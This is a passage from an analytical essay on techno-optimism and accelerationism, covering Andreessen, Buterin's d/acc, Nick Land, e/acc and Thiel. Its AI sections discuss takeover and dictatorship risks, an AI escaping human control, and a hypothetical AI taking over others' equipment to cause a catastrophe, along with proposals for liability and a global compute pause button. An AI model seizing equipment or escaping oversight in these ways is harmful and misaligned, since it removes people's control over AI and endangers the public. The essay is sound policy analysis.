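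He disagrees with the manifesto about what companies will build if they simply maximize profit. He says the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. He credits this progress to deliberate human action rather than an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'".

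Solar power is a good example of why profit alone can be slow to advance a technology. For decades, panels have become about 20 percent cheaper each time the world's total installed capacity doubled, so ten doublings cut the price to about 11 percent of where it began. But the first buyers pay the full price, and most of the benefit goes to later buyers and rival manufacturers. Germany addressed this problem from 2000 by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity. Andreessen could fairly reply that fierce competition among manufacturers, mostly Chinese and often subsidized, then produced most of the cost cuts.

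### Telling defence from offence

Buterin proposes d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He defines attack broadly, as acting against other people's interests in ways they feel they must respond to. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He thinks these qualities go together because free societies last longer where defence is easy. For example, Switzerland, which has referendums and a weak central government, owes some of its independence to its mountains.

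| Field | Threat | What Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and disaster | Infrastructure that can survive the loss of long supply chains; satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filtering, early detection, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking and surveillance | Secure chips and operating systems; cryptography that proves a fact without revealing private data |
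| Information | Lies and scams | X's Community Notes, prediction markets, wallets that warn of fraud |

Buterin separates the last two fields by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everybody agrees that a thief who empties a digital wallet is an attacker, but fewer agree on who is lying in a political argument. The last field is therefore the hardest to justify as neutral technology, and Buterin admits that he is partly "shoehorning" some of it into the category of defence.

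Bostrom proposed the idea behind d/acc in 2002, calling it "differential technological development." Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on democracy. He also calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc, so he is offering the same programme to two movements that are hostile to each other.

### Why Buterin makes an exception of AI

Buterin thinks that people who were pessimistic about earlier technologies, from the printing press to the aeroplane, were wrong on balance. But he puts AI in a different class, as a new type of mind that might overtake human intelligence. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys, which is one of the few precedents and a discouraging one.

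He takes extinction seriously, citing a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance. (Fewer than one in five of the researchers contacted for that survey replied.) He also worries that humans could survive as the machines' pets. He sees the humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels that way, though people most often chose those novels when he asked them to name an appealing story about superintelligent AI. He fears dictatorship too, because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but a ruler with robots wouldn't need them. He notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and suspects that a government could control a country with as few.

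For this reason he distrusts plans to give one careful organization a monopoly on advanced AI. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see AI monopolized or delayed by ten years, varying who the monopolist would be. A majority chose delay every time, though his followers are not a random sample. Andreessen warns that regulation will hand AI to a small elite, but many people who fear that outcome apparently prefer to go slowly.

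Buterin isn't convinced that competition will keep AI companies in balance either. Ethereum's users worked constantly to stop any one program from running most of the network, and they reduced the leading program's share from above 70 percent to under 45. He expects superintelligent systems that improve themselves to be much harder to balance. He hopes people will use AI as a tool, then connect their brains to computers, and eventually merge with the machines, though he concedes that the later stages "get weird". This is his most speculative proposal, and a reader can accept the rest of d/acc without it.

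### Liability and a pause button

In 2023 Buterin said little about how to slow dangerous AI. In *d/acc* (2025), he says the best criticism came from AI safety researchers. They told him that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the defences he proposed, so someone must also slow dangerous AI.

Buterin is wary of detailed rules. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, well below that threshold. Buterin also points out that governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

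He would therefore start with liability, letting people sue for the damage AI does. He would hold users responsible first, and then the companies that offer or develop the AI, since users often can't pay. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI takes over someone's equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner should be liable. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their machines, but it could also punish victims. If OpenAI's agents had caused a catastrophe from Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to pay for it.

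If liability isn't enough, he wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization every week. Each signature would cover all of these chips, so nobody could switch off the civilian ones and leave the military ones running. Ordinary laptops would be exempt.

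If the computing power used for leading models grows about fourfold a year, as it did in the early 2020s, a 90 percent cut would set developers back about 20 months and a 99 percent cut more than three years. They would keep what they had learned, so the setback would be smaller than that. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

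He says that merely having the button would do developers little harm, but any of the three bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each body had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally failing to sign in a given week, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 14 percent. The power to stop AI is still less dangerous than a monopoly on using AI, but a body with that power could demand a lot in return for its signature.

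Buterin still preferred the button in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*, he argued for building emergency controls instead of slowing AI immediately. Amodei later proposed that companies slow down before an emergency. The practical problem with waiting is that a button works only on chips that contain it, and data centres keep their old chips for years, so if a crisis is as close as Amodei fears, manufacturers should already have been installing it.

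### Safety and sustainability as progress

Andreessen lists "sustainability" among the ideas he considers enemies, along with "tech ethics" and "risk management". The physicist Mark Buchanan, himself a techno-optimist, objected in *Techno-optimism needs a reality check*, a 2024 article in Nature Physics. He argues that every technology has consequences people must deal with, and points to research on safer plastics and better recycling. A plastic that is easy to recycle is a better plastic, so a chemist who invents one is advancing technology. Andreessen lists "de-growth" separately, so he seems to oppose sustainability itself, not only its use as an excuse for growing less.

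Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, offers a full alternative to Andreessen's manifesto in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He describes science, technology and industry as good "not in themselves", but because they promote human well-being. He finished serializing the book in 2025, and MIT Press will publish a revised version. His chapter on what he calls solutionism, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, includes some history of the idea.

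In the 1890s, fire insurers discovered that badly made electrical goods were burning down buildings they had thought safe. They sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories, whose engineers tested products and labelled the ones that passed. One cheap toaster caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 the laboratory had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance, and shoppers would pay more for products with its label. Andreessen could cite this story in support of his own view, because the insurers had their own money at stake and hardly needed the government.

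Car exhaust fits his argument less well. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust gases, but cars didn't carry catalytic converters as standard until 1975, after California and Congress had demanded drastic cuts in emissions. Buying a converter would have made almost no difference to the air a driver breathed, since nearly all the smog came from other people's cars, so there was little profit in selling one voluntarily. By the early 1980s, Crawford reports, emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide had fallen 96 percent from their 1960s levels.

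Crawford concludes that there is no trade-off between safety and progress, because safety is part of progress. This is too strong. In his own account, engineers first reduced emissions by adjusting the spark timing, which made the cars burn more fuel. People can reasonably count a slower, safer technology as progress, but they still have to decide how much speed to give up for safety.

### Acemoglu and Johnson on who gets the gains

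The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has made most people richer only when institutions such as unions, elections and competitive labour markets forced its owners to share the gains. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made cotton far cheaper to clean and helped turn the American South into the world's main supplier. Planters responded by expanding slavery, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Enslaved workers produced far more than before but could not bargain for a share of the gains.

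Britain is Acemoglu and Johnson's main example of industrialization going badly for workers and then well. Robert Allen's figures show that wages rose much more slowly than output in the early Industrial Revolution, but he estimates that between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the change partly to workers who organized and won the vote, and partly to technologies such as the railways, which created new kinds of work instead of only replacing old ones. For the same reason, they want governments to use taxes and subsidies to encourage AI that helps workers.

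The timing fits their theory, but it also fits others. Allen himself put more weight on capital, which was scarce at first and which factory owners built up from their profits until wages could catch up. Most British working men couldn't vote until 1867 or 1884, well after wages had started rising. I find the cotton gin example more convincing, because the law of slavery plainly determined who got the gains. It also limits what Andreessen can infer from Nordhaus. Even if 98 percent of an innovation's value goes to people other than the innovator, some people may get nothing or be much worse off.

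### A test case: DNA made to order

Steering technology depends on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, which is hard in biotechnology. Laboratories can now make DNA from a sequence that a customer designs on a computer, and Buterin notes in *My techno-optimism* that the DNA can arrive within five days.

This is very useful for defence, but also for attack. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA they had ordered by mail. They wanted to make a better vaccine, but people with bad intentions could learn from their work.

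DNA synthesis is useful to both attackers and defenders, but making it cheaper probably helps attackers more, because they can skip the testing, authorization and distribution that a vaccine requires. Moderna's vaccine took two days to design but eleven months to test and authorize, and then it had to be given to billions of people.

More specific technologies are much easier to sort. Many DNA companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and better checks are clearly defensive. But these checks work best while most orders go through a few companies. Machines that print DNA in any laboratory could bypass them unless manufacturers built checks into the machines. Buterin's aims of decentralization and defense conflict here, because decentralizing the technology makes it harder to defend against.

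Air filters pass the test easily because they work against germs that nobody has identified yet and are hard to use to hurt anyone. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because of good filters and because 60 percent of people wear masks or stay home when they should. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect eight others, which is roughly what some researchers estimated for the Omicron variant of Covid. If the cooperative 60 percent neither catch nor spread the disease, that number falls to 3.2. The filters would then have to stop 69 percent of the remaining infections to bring it below one. That would be difficult, but engineers could work on it without anyone having to slow medical research.

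### Whether anyone can know the right direction

Accelerationists reply that all this assumes a foresight nobody has. Andreessen makes the same argument for markets in the manifesto, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that knowledge is too scattered for planners to use. Accelerationists have good examples. The mathematician G. H. Hardy was pleased in 1940 that number theory had no military use, but it now protects military communications. The chips that train AI descend from ones designed for video games, which a committee on AI safety in 1999 probably wouldn't have thought to discuss. Governments also often make bad choices about which technologies to support. The supersonic Concorde, whose retirement Thiel mourns, was a British and French government project that never came close to earning back its cost.

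David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. The dilemma supports Andreessen's case against early bans, but it is also a reason to doubt that society can build first and fix things later.

People sometimes recognize a technology's dangers early enough to act. In 1925, when leaded petrol had been on sale for only about two years, several American health experts warned that it would slowly poison the public. The knowledge was available and not too scattered to use, but the industry won the argument, and the United States didn't ban the fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

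Governments can also set a goal without choosing the technology. The American clean-air laws limited tailpipe emissions and left engineers to work out how to meet the limits. General Motors tried steam cars, which took minutes to warm up and got less than about 10 miles to the gallon. Carmakers adopted the catalytic converter because it worked better. Lead ruins the catalysts, so the same laws also helped drive leaded petrol off the market. Hayek's argument against officials choosing a technology is strong, but it has little force against a limit on smog.

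Andreessen is less modest about the direction technology should take than his reply requires. In the manifesto he praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a government plan. His firm also decides which technologies to fund. He could say that investors risk their own capital and that if one firm is wrong, another may be right. That is a fair defence of having many investors, and Buterin, who has funded work on air quality and open-source vaccines, relies on it too.

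But competition corrects mistakes only when somebody notices them and can still change course. Concorde's backers lost money and airlines went on flying ordinary jets. With an engineered plague or an AI that escapes human control, there might be nobody able to learn from the mistake, so making a rough guess beforehand about which direction technology should take is better than waiting to be certain.

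## Where Andreessen's accelerationism comes from

In the manifesto, Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, by which he means faster progress. Most people who used the word before him meant something stranger. Some hoped that speeding up capitalism would destroy it. Nick Land, whom Andreessen credits with the idea of the techno-capital machine, thought that capitalism and technology would supersede humans.

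### From Marx to Land

In Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), the Accelerationists want to give ordinary people the technology that a few self-appointed gods keep for themselves, a goal Andreessen would probably share. The British theorist Benjamin Noys used the word "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticize certain French philosophers, and some of those philosophers' admirers then adopted it. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land accepts the name but traces the idea to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari.

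Deleuze and Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to do, or whether it might be better to go further into it and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They thought capitalism was very good at what they called deterritorialization, which means loosening people and things from their fixed places and roles. For example, a field that one family has farmed for centuries becomes a plot that anybody can buy, and the farmer's children become workers who can go anywhere. Land finds a similar idea in an 1848 speech in which Karl Marx said he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

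Marx, Deleuze and Guattari all hoped to get beyond capitalism. Land followed their advice but did not share that hope. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and had a cult following there for his "radical anti-humanism", according to *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a New Yorker profile reposted by Kritik Bakis. It also reports that he once lay on the floor at a conference reciting cut-up poetry over jungle music. In his view, capitalism constantly destroys and rebuilds itself, so intensifying it is the same as destroying it.

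In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to reclaim accelerationism for the left by keeping the technology and getting rid of capitalism. Land replied that anything able to keep acceleration going "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This makes him right by definition, because if capital means whatever speeds things up, any socialist program that did so would count as capitalist.

### Land's runaway process

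Land explains his theory with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by switching the heating off when the room gets warm. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker has the opposite effect, because each sound comes back louder until the system howls. Land thinks the modern economy works like the microphone. Markets reward better machines, better machines create bigger markets, and the profits pay for more machines. He concludes that mankind is the process's "temporary host, not its master," and that the process has no purpose except its own growth.

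Land had put this more luridly in his 1994 essay "Meltdown". It begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity" as markets learn to manufacture intelligence (quoted in Hickman 2014, *Technocapitalism*). His best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" (quoted in D'Ancona, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). Land doesn't deny that merchants, empires and laws exist, but he treats them as surface effects of the runaway process underneath (Epoch Magazine).

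Some of Land's argument is plausible. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and a factory owner who refuses to cut costs may lose her business to one who does, whatever either of them wants. Land also wrote about markets manufacturing intelligence when the web was barely known, which looks more perceptive now than it did then. But it doesn't follow that people can't steer the process. Fire also feeds on itself, and people have long controlled it well enough to cook with it. When Congress demanded cleaner cars, competing carmakers built them. Land would say that such restraints only delay the process, but he gives no way to tell a delay from a change of course. His 1994 prediction that nothing human would make it out of the near future also hasn't come true in the more than thirty years since.

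### The physics of e/acc

The e/acc movement began as a half-joke on Twitter. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announcing the movement in May 2022, and several other users rudely asking what e/acc was. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous writer, set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

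Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and dissipates it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter turns more free energy (energy that can do work) into entropy.
3. Life, intelligence, companies and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing this.
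4. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and build civilizations that use more and more energy.

Jezos and bayeslord base the first step on a real result in physics, which relates the chance of a process running forwards to the chance of it running backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^(ΔS ÷ k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is a constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times more likely to run forwards than backwards. This is why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the formula only compares a process with its own reversal, while the second step depends on comparing a galaxy full of cities with an empty one. England's hypothesis goes further than the formula, but physicists have found the effect only in some systems and have not established it as a general law.

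Entropy would also be an odd thing to aim for. The Earth reflects some 50,000 terawatts of sunlight back into space, while all of humanity uses about 20. Painting the planet black would turn about 2,500 times as much free energy into heat as the human economy does, and would kill nearly everyone. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this problem by changing the goal partway through. Early in the *Notes* they say the universe favours entropy, but when they later describe its "will", they say civilizations convert energy "to utility". Utility is a much better goal, but thermodynamics doesn't favour it, and they don't say whose utility counts.

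Better physics wouldn't fix the problem with the fourth step. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer that something is good because the universe does it. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem could use her nutrients. According to the forum contributor, e/acc's followers reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. But if resistance is certain to fail, a movement to help the universe is unnecessary.

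Jezos and bayeslord argue for free markets on separate grounds, using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in its fitness. Suppose half of an economy's capital is in firms growing by 3 percent a year and half in firms growing by 1 percent. The average is 2 percent and the variance is 0.01 squared, so the average growth rate starts to rise by a hundredth of a percentage point a year as the faster firms come to make up more of the total. If the two rates are 12 percent and –8 percent, the average is still 2 percent, but the average rises a hundred times as fast. They conclude that regulators should leave the variation among firms alone.

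That is a good argument for letting many people try different things. But fitness in this theorem means only growth, so a company that grew by selling heroin would count as very fit. Competition also reduces the variety it depends on, and none is left once the fastest-growing firms own everything. Somebody then has to keep the market open to newcomers, possibly a regulator.

The most controversial passage in the *Notes* concerns who will live in this future. Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon's faction goes further and calls itself post-humanist, because it thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. The *Notes* compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also argue that humans would never have existed if earlier species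 had been afraid of evolving into new ones, which may be true, but *Homo erectus* did not benefit from being replaced.

One of Verdon's defenders, a contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls it a smear to suggest that Verdon would be happy for AI to kill everyone, since he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants a dead universe, but it doesn't tell us whether he would mind a universe full of conscious machines and no people, which supporters of the successor view would accept. The *Notes* also dismiss the danger of intelligent but unconscious machines because conscious ones would supposedly outcompete them, but Jezos and bayeslord offer no evidence for that.

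Verdon now runs Extropic, a startup that designs chips that compute with random thermal noise. Andreessen's firm has kept up the connection. It lists a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, "Who Controls AI Acceleration?", alongside *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode it reissued in January 2026.

### What Andreessen took and what he changed

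Andreessen talked with both e/acc founders on Twitter about seven months before he published the manifesto. In a rough, unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", unlike people who want to speed things up to break them, and says he isn't sure he is a full member of their movement. He argues, as Thiel could have, that progress has been too slow since the 1970s and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over how to divide what exists. When he asks whether that is e/acc, Jezos answers, "Nailed it", so their agreement doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

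The conversation then turned to Land. Andreessen warned that he was no expert. In his summary, science, technology and finance came together a few centuries ago, and companies are a crude form of AI that people have been building ever since. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, remarked that the machine might not work for humanity's benefit. Andreessen agreed that this was Land's view, in which mankind "has been enslaved to it".

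So when Andreessen wrote in October that the machine "works for us", he knew he was reversing Land. He may have picked up the phrase "techno-capital machine" through e/acc, since Jezos used it repeatedly in that conversation, whereas Land wrote of a "technocapital singularity" in "Meltdown".

| | Land | Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress | Commerce and industry feeding each other | Matter capturing more energy, now through capitalism | Markets and technology feeding each other |
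| What it is for | Its own growth | More intelligence, using more energy | Human welfare |
| Where humans fit | Temporary hosts | One form of intelligence among several | Masters of technology |
| What people should do | Very little, since it is too late | Speed it up | Speed it up |

The last three centuries can't show whether Land or Andreessen is right about this. Living standards rose enormously, as Andreessen says, but a parasite that depends on its host also benefits from keeping it well fed. The theories' predictions differ only once the economy can do without people, as it can do without Anna once her work is worth only 80 cents a day.

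Andreessen writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". Mastery normally includes the power to slow something down, but he calls people murderers for using that power on AI. He could reply that he objects to a few officials deciding for everyone else. But then the masters are buyers and investors, each making small decisions, and Land's theory is about the combined effect of those decisions.

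### A line from Marinetti

The Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti published his Futurist manifesto on the front page of Le Figaro in February 1909, declaring a racing car more beautiful than a famous Greek statue in the Louvre. Andreessen, who writes of the "eros" of the train and the car, borrows three sentences from the manifesto, introducing them only as a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place". He leaves the first two, about beauty and struggle, almost unchanged. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (Artefacts of Writing, 2025) prints Marinetti's original version of the third.

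| Author | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Marinetti, 1909 | "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" |
| Andreessen, 2023 | "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" |

Both men go on to say that the assault should make those forces "bow before man". Changing "poetry" to "technology" makes the sentence more sensible, because a vaccine can defeat a force of nature and a poem can't. It also makes the sentence more alarming, because technology includes bombs, so the violence could be literal.

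Andreessen left out the part two points later where Marinetti glorifies war as the world's only hygiene and professes contempt for women. The part he kept also fits poorly with Land's views, since Marinetti wants the universe to submit to man and Land thinks humanity is nearing its end.

### Nietzsche's Last Man

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen names Nietzsche's Last Man as an enemy and quotes a long passage about him. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd about the superman, a higher kind of human being that he says people should try to create. When the crowd shows no interest, he tries to shame them by describing the Last Man, the most contemptible creature he can think of. The Last Man is comfortable, takes no risks, wants what everybody else wants, and believes he has discovered happiness. Andreessen's quotation stops before the end of the scene,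 when the crowd shouts for Zarathustra to turn them into Last Men.

That ending is awkward for him, because the manifesto promises a world of cheap comfort and Nietzsche thought comfort produced Last Men. Andreessen quotes Andy Warhol's praise of America as a place where the president and a bum drink the same Coke, "and all the Cokes are good". Nietzsche's Last Men live the same way: "Everyone wants the same; everyone is the same". Andreessen answers that markets keep people working and striving, which is why he objects to paying them a basic income, but he also wants AI to do more and more of the work.

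Andreessen also uses Nietzsche to explain his opponents. He writes that they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the bitterness that leads weak people to condemn strength as wicked. In the Twitter conversation, he applied the related idea of "slave morality" to effective altruists. Some critics of technology may well be bitter, but their criticisms could still be right.

### Reactionary futurism

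Ezra Klein of the New York Times called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" in a column excerpted in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023). He meant that Andreessen combines a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's excitement about what comes next. Klein concedes that regulators have been too hard on nuclear power and that the left in particular has trouble valuing individual achievement. But he notes that Andreessen says nothing about the rapid progress in solar, wind and batteries, and suspects this is because public policy deserves much of the credit. He predicts that Andreessen's contempt for the rest of society will turn people against growth and slow down the future Andreessen wants.

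Andreessen's mood is more reactionary than his proposals. He writes that people honoured technology for hundreds of years until a "demoralization campaign" began six decades ago, and he wants to revive the old courage and ambition. But he doesn't call for a return to the old institutions, and he lists "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies.

### The comparison with a creed

The political scientist Henry Farrell called the manifesto a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the statement of faith that many Christians recite in church (Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*). The historian Adam Tooze also likened the repeated "We believe" to a Christian profession of faith, and called the manifesto an American, "faith-based view of history". Andreessen himself says he has come "to bring the good news" and calls his favourite authors patron saints. He also writes that markets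 are good because they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

The comparison of style is a weak criticism by itself, since a creed can be true. Farrell's longer essay, *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), compares Andreessen's ideas to those of the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon's followers, who believed in the early nineteenth century that progress entitled engineers and scientists to reorganize society. Hayek, one of Andreessen's patron saints, later mocked this belief as the "religion of the engineers". Farrell thinks Andreessen has revived it, with the market in place of the state. He says believers in both versions use a splendid future to dismiss present disagreements, and treat anyone who objects to a small elite as an enemy of progress.

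Andreessen could fairly reply that replacing the state with the market changes nearly everything. Saint-Simon wanted a council of 21 people to direct the world's scientific progress, whereas a venture capitalist can't make anybody buy what his companies sell. But Farrell's point about disagreement still holds. Whether workers or owners gain from AI depends partly on politics, yet Andreessen writes as though everyone who loves progress must want the same policies.

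Andreessen also makes the religious comparison. After an attack on Sam Altman in 2026, leading advocates of AI safety condemned the violence, but Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" share moral and legal responsibility for what their followers do (Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026)). He had worried about this for years, and said in the 2023 conversation that someone who believed the world was ending "would do anything" and that he had not opened physical mail since the Unabomber's campaign. His fear is reasonable, but holding writers responsible for their followers is risky for him, because a reader who literally believed that slowing AI is murder might also resort to violence.

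### How much a reading list proves

Some critics go further and link Andreessen's ideas to fascism or authoritarianism. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) says that he quotes an Italian fascist while "envisioning a race of technologically-augmented 'supermen'". Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, an episode of a podcast on capitalism, considers his use of Land as part of the evidence on that question. Third Bit (2026) describes his manifesto as part of a wider pattern in which billionaires tell the old authoritarian story that they alone can lead everyone to a better future, and also own the platforms where people would argue about it.

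Marinetti became a fascist. He helped write the movement's manifesto in 1919, and Mussolini later gave him a seat in the Italian academy. That history is a reason to take his tone seriously, since he was enthusiastic about violence ten years before the party existed. But Andreessen's use of Marinetti's words is weak evidence that he shares Marinetti's politics. The demands in the 1919 manifesto included a minimum wage, an eight-hour day and a heavy tax on capital, whereas Andreessen left the Democrats partly over a proposed tax on billionaires.

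The "supermen" are also less sinister than they sound. The word appears in a heading, and in the section under it Andreessen recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams. He doesn't describe a new race there, and elsewhere in the manifesto he writes that technology "doesn't care about your ethnicity, race, religion". Still, he put the word a few lines above Marinetti, and he must have known how it would sound.

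Andreessen's statements about government also separate him from Land, who by then had rejected democracy and equality and preferred states run like companies. Andreessen names "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism" as enemies and writes that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoting that passage, found "nothing objectionable" in it (Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*). Authoritarians have praised liberty before, so neither this passage nor a quotation from a poet settles what Andreessen would support in practice. Critics who want to prove the charge of authoritarianism would find better evidence in what he has funded and campaigned for.

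The 56 patron saints are even weaker evidence. They include Land, Marinetti, Nietzsche and both e/acc founders, but about a third are economists, five of whom have won the Nobel prize. The list also includes Brad DeLong, who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury; John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel; Ludwig von Mises, who had to flee Europe after the Nazis seized his papers; and Bertrand Russell, who went to prison for opposing the First World War, which Marinetti had been eager to fight. Nobody could believe everything these people believed, so a critic who picks out Land and a defender who picks out Adam Smith are both choosing the evidence that suits them.

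Being on the list has probably helped Land more than Andreessen. In *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, Sobchak introduces Land to Spectator readers partly by his place on the list. Andreessen claims that anyone who reads the 56 people on it will become a techno-optimist. That isn't true of Land, who expected technology to destroy humanity, or of Russell, whose short 1924 book *Icarus* was about his fear that science would give more power to the powerful instead of making people happy.

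## Thiel's argument that fear of catastrophe leads to world tyranny

Andreessen called AI regulation the foundation of a new totalitarianism, but he said little about how one would lead to the other. Thiel has worked on that question for almost twenty years. Without its religious vocabulary, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Since 1945, people have been able to build technologies that could destroy civilization.
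2. Fear of this makes people want somebody to control those technologies everywhere, since one country that refused could still ruin all the others.
3. Control strong enough to do that would take a world government that watches everybody.
4. Such a government would be a tyranny, with no rival states to check it and nowhere to escape to.
5. Frightened people would accept it anyway, because it would promise to keep them safe.
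6. So people should fear that promise even more than the catastrophes.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, Thiel said that people should take apocalyptic fears about AI seriously. He also wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the usual list of existential risks, and called it "at least as scary as the others".

### The Antichrist and the restrainer

In the Bible, the word "Antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come. Later Christians combined these antichrists, the "man of lawlessness" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, and the beasts of Revelation into a single ruler who deceives the whole world shortly before it ends.

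Thiel uses the word "Antichrist" loosely. He told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that it can mean a type of person (such as Nero or Napoleon), a system (such as communism), or the final dictator of a world state. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist always imitates Christ and claims to improve on him, so he would probably look like "a great humanitarian" and perhaps an effective altruist. Thiel's favourite example is forced charity. Christ told people to act like the Good Samaritan, but a state that compelled everyone to do so would be doing nearly the opposite.

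Paul also says that something holds back the man of lawlessness, but not what it is. The Greek word for it is *katechon*, the restrainer, and early Christian writers such as Tertullian thought it was the Roman Empire. Thiel told Cowen that anti-communism played this part from 1949 to 1989. He doesn't rely much on the idea, because he thinks whatever fights the Antichrist tends to become like him. Once the anti-communists had won, he said, they could have gone home, but the first President Bush announced a new world order instead. For the same reason, Thiel thinks the United States could be either the restrainer or the Antichrist.

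### What he takes from Schmitt and Girard

Thiel first put these ideas together in *The Straussian Moment*, an essay he wrote after the attacks of September 11 that draws heavily on the German legal scholar Carl Schmitt. Schmitt believed that politics consists of dividing people into friends and enemies. He thought a state that included all of humanity would have no enemies, so politics would end and people would have nothing left to do but amuse themselves. Thiel explains that Schmitt feared only the Antichrist could bring this about, by persuading people that "the age of security dawns".

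Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and publicly defended Hitler's murder of his opponents the next year. Thiel told Cowen that Schmitt showed very bad judgment but distanced himself from the party a few years later. That account is too kind, because it was the SS that turned on Schmitt, in 1936, and he kept his professorship until 1945. Still, Thiel doesn't adopt Schmitt's remedy. He argued in 2007 that if the West fought its enemies with a crusader's zeal, it would win only by becoming like them.

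René Girard influenced Thiel more. Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* reports that Thiel belonged to a study group of about ten people around Girard. Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying each other, so two neighbours may fight over a field mainly because each sees the other wants it. As such rivalries spread, a community nears a war of all against all, until everyone turns on one victim. Killing him brings peace, and the killers later tell a myth in which he was guilty.

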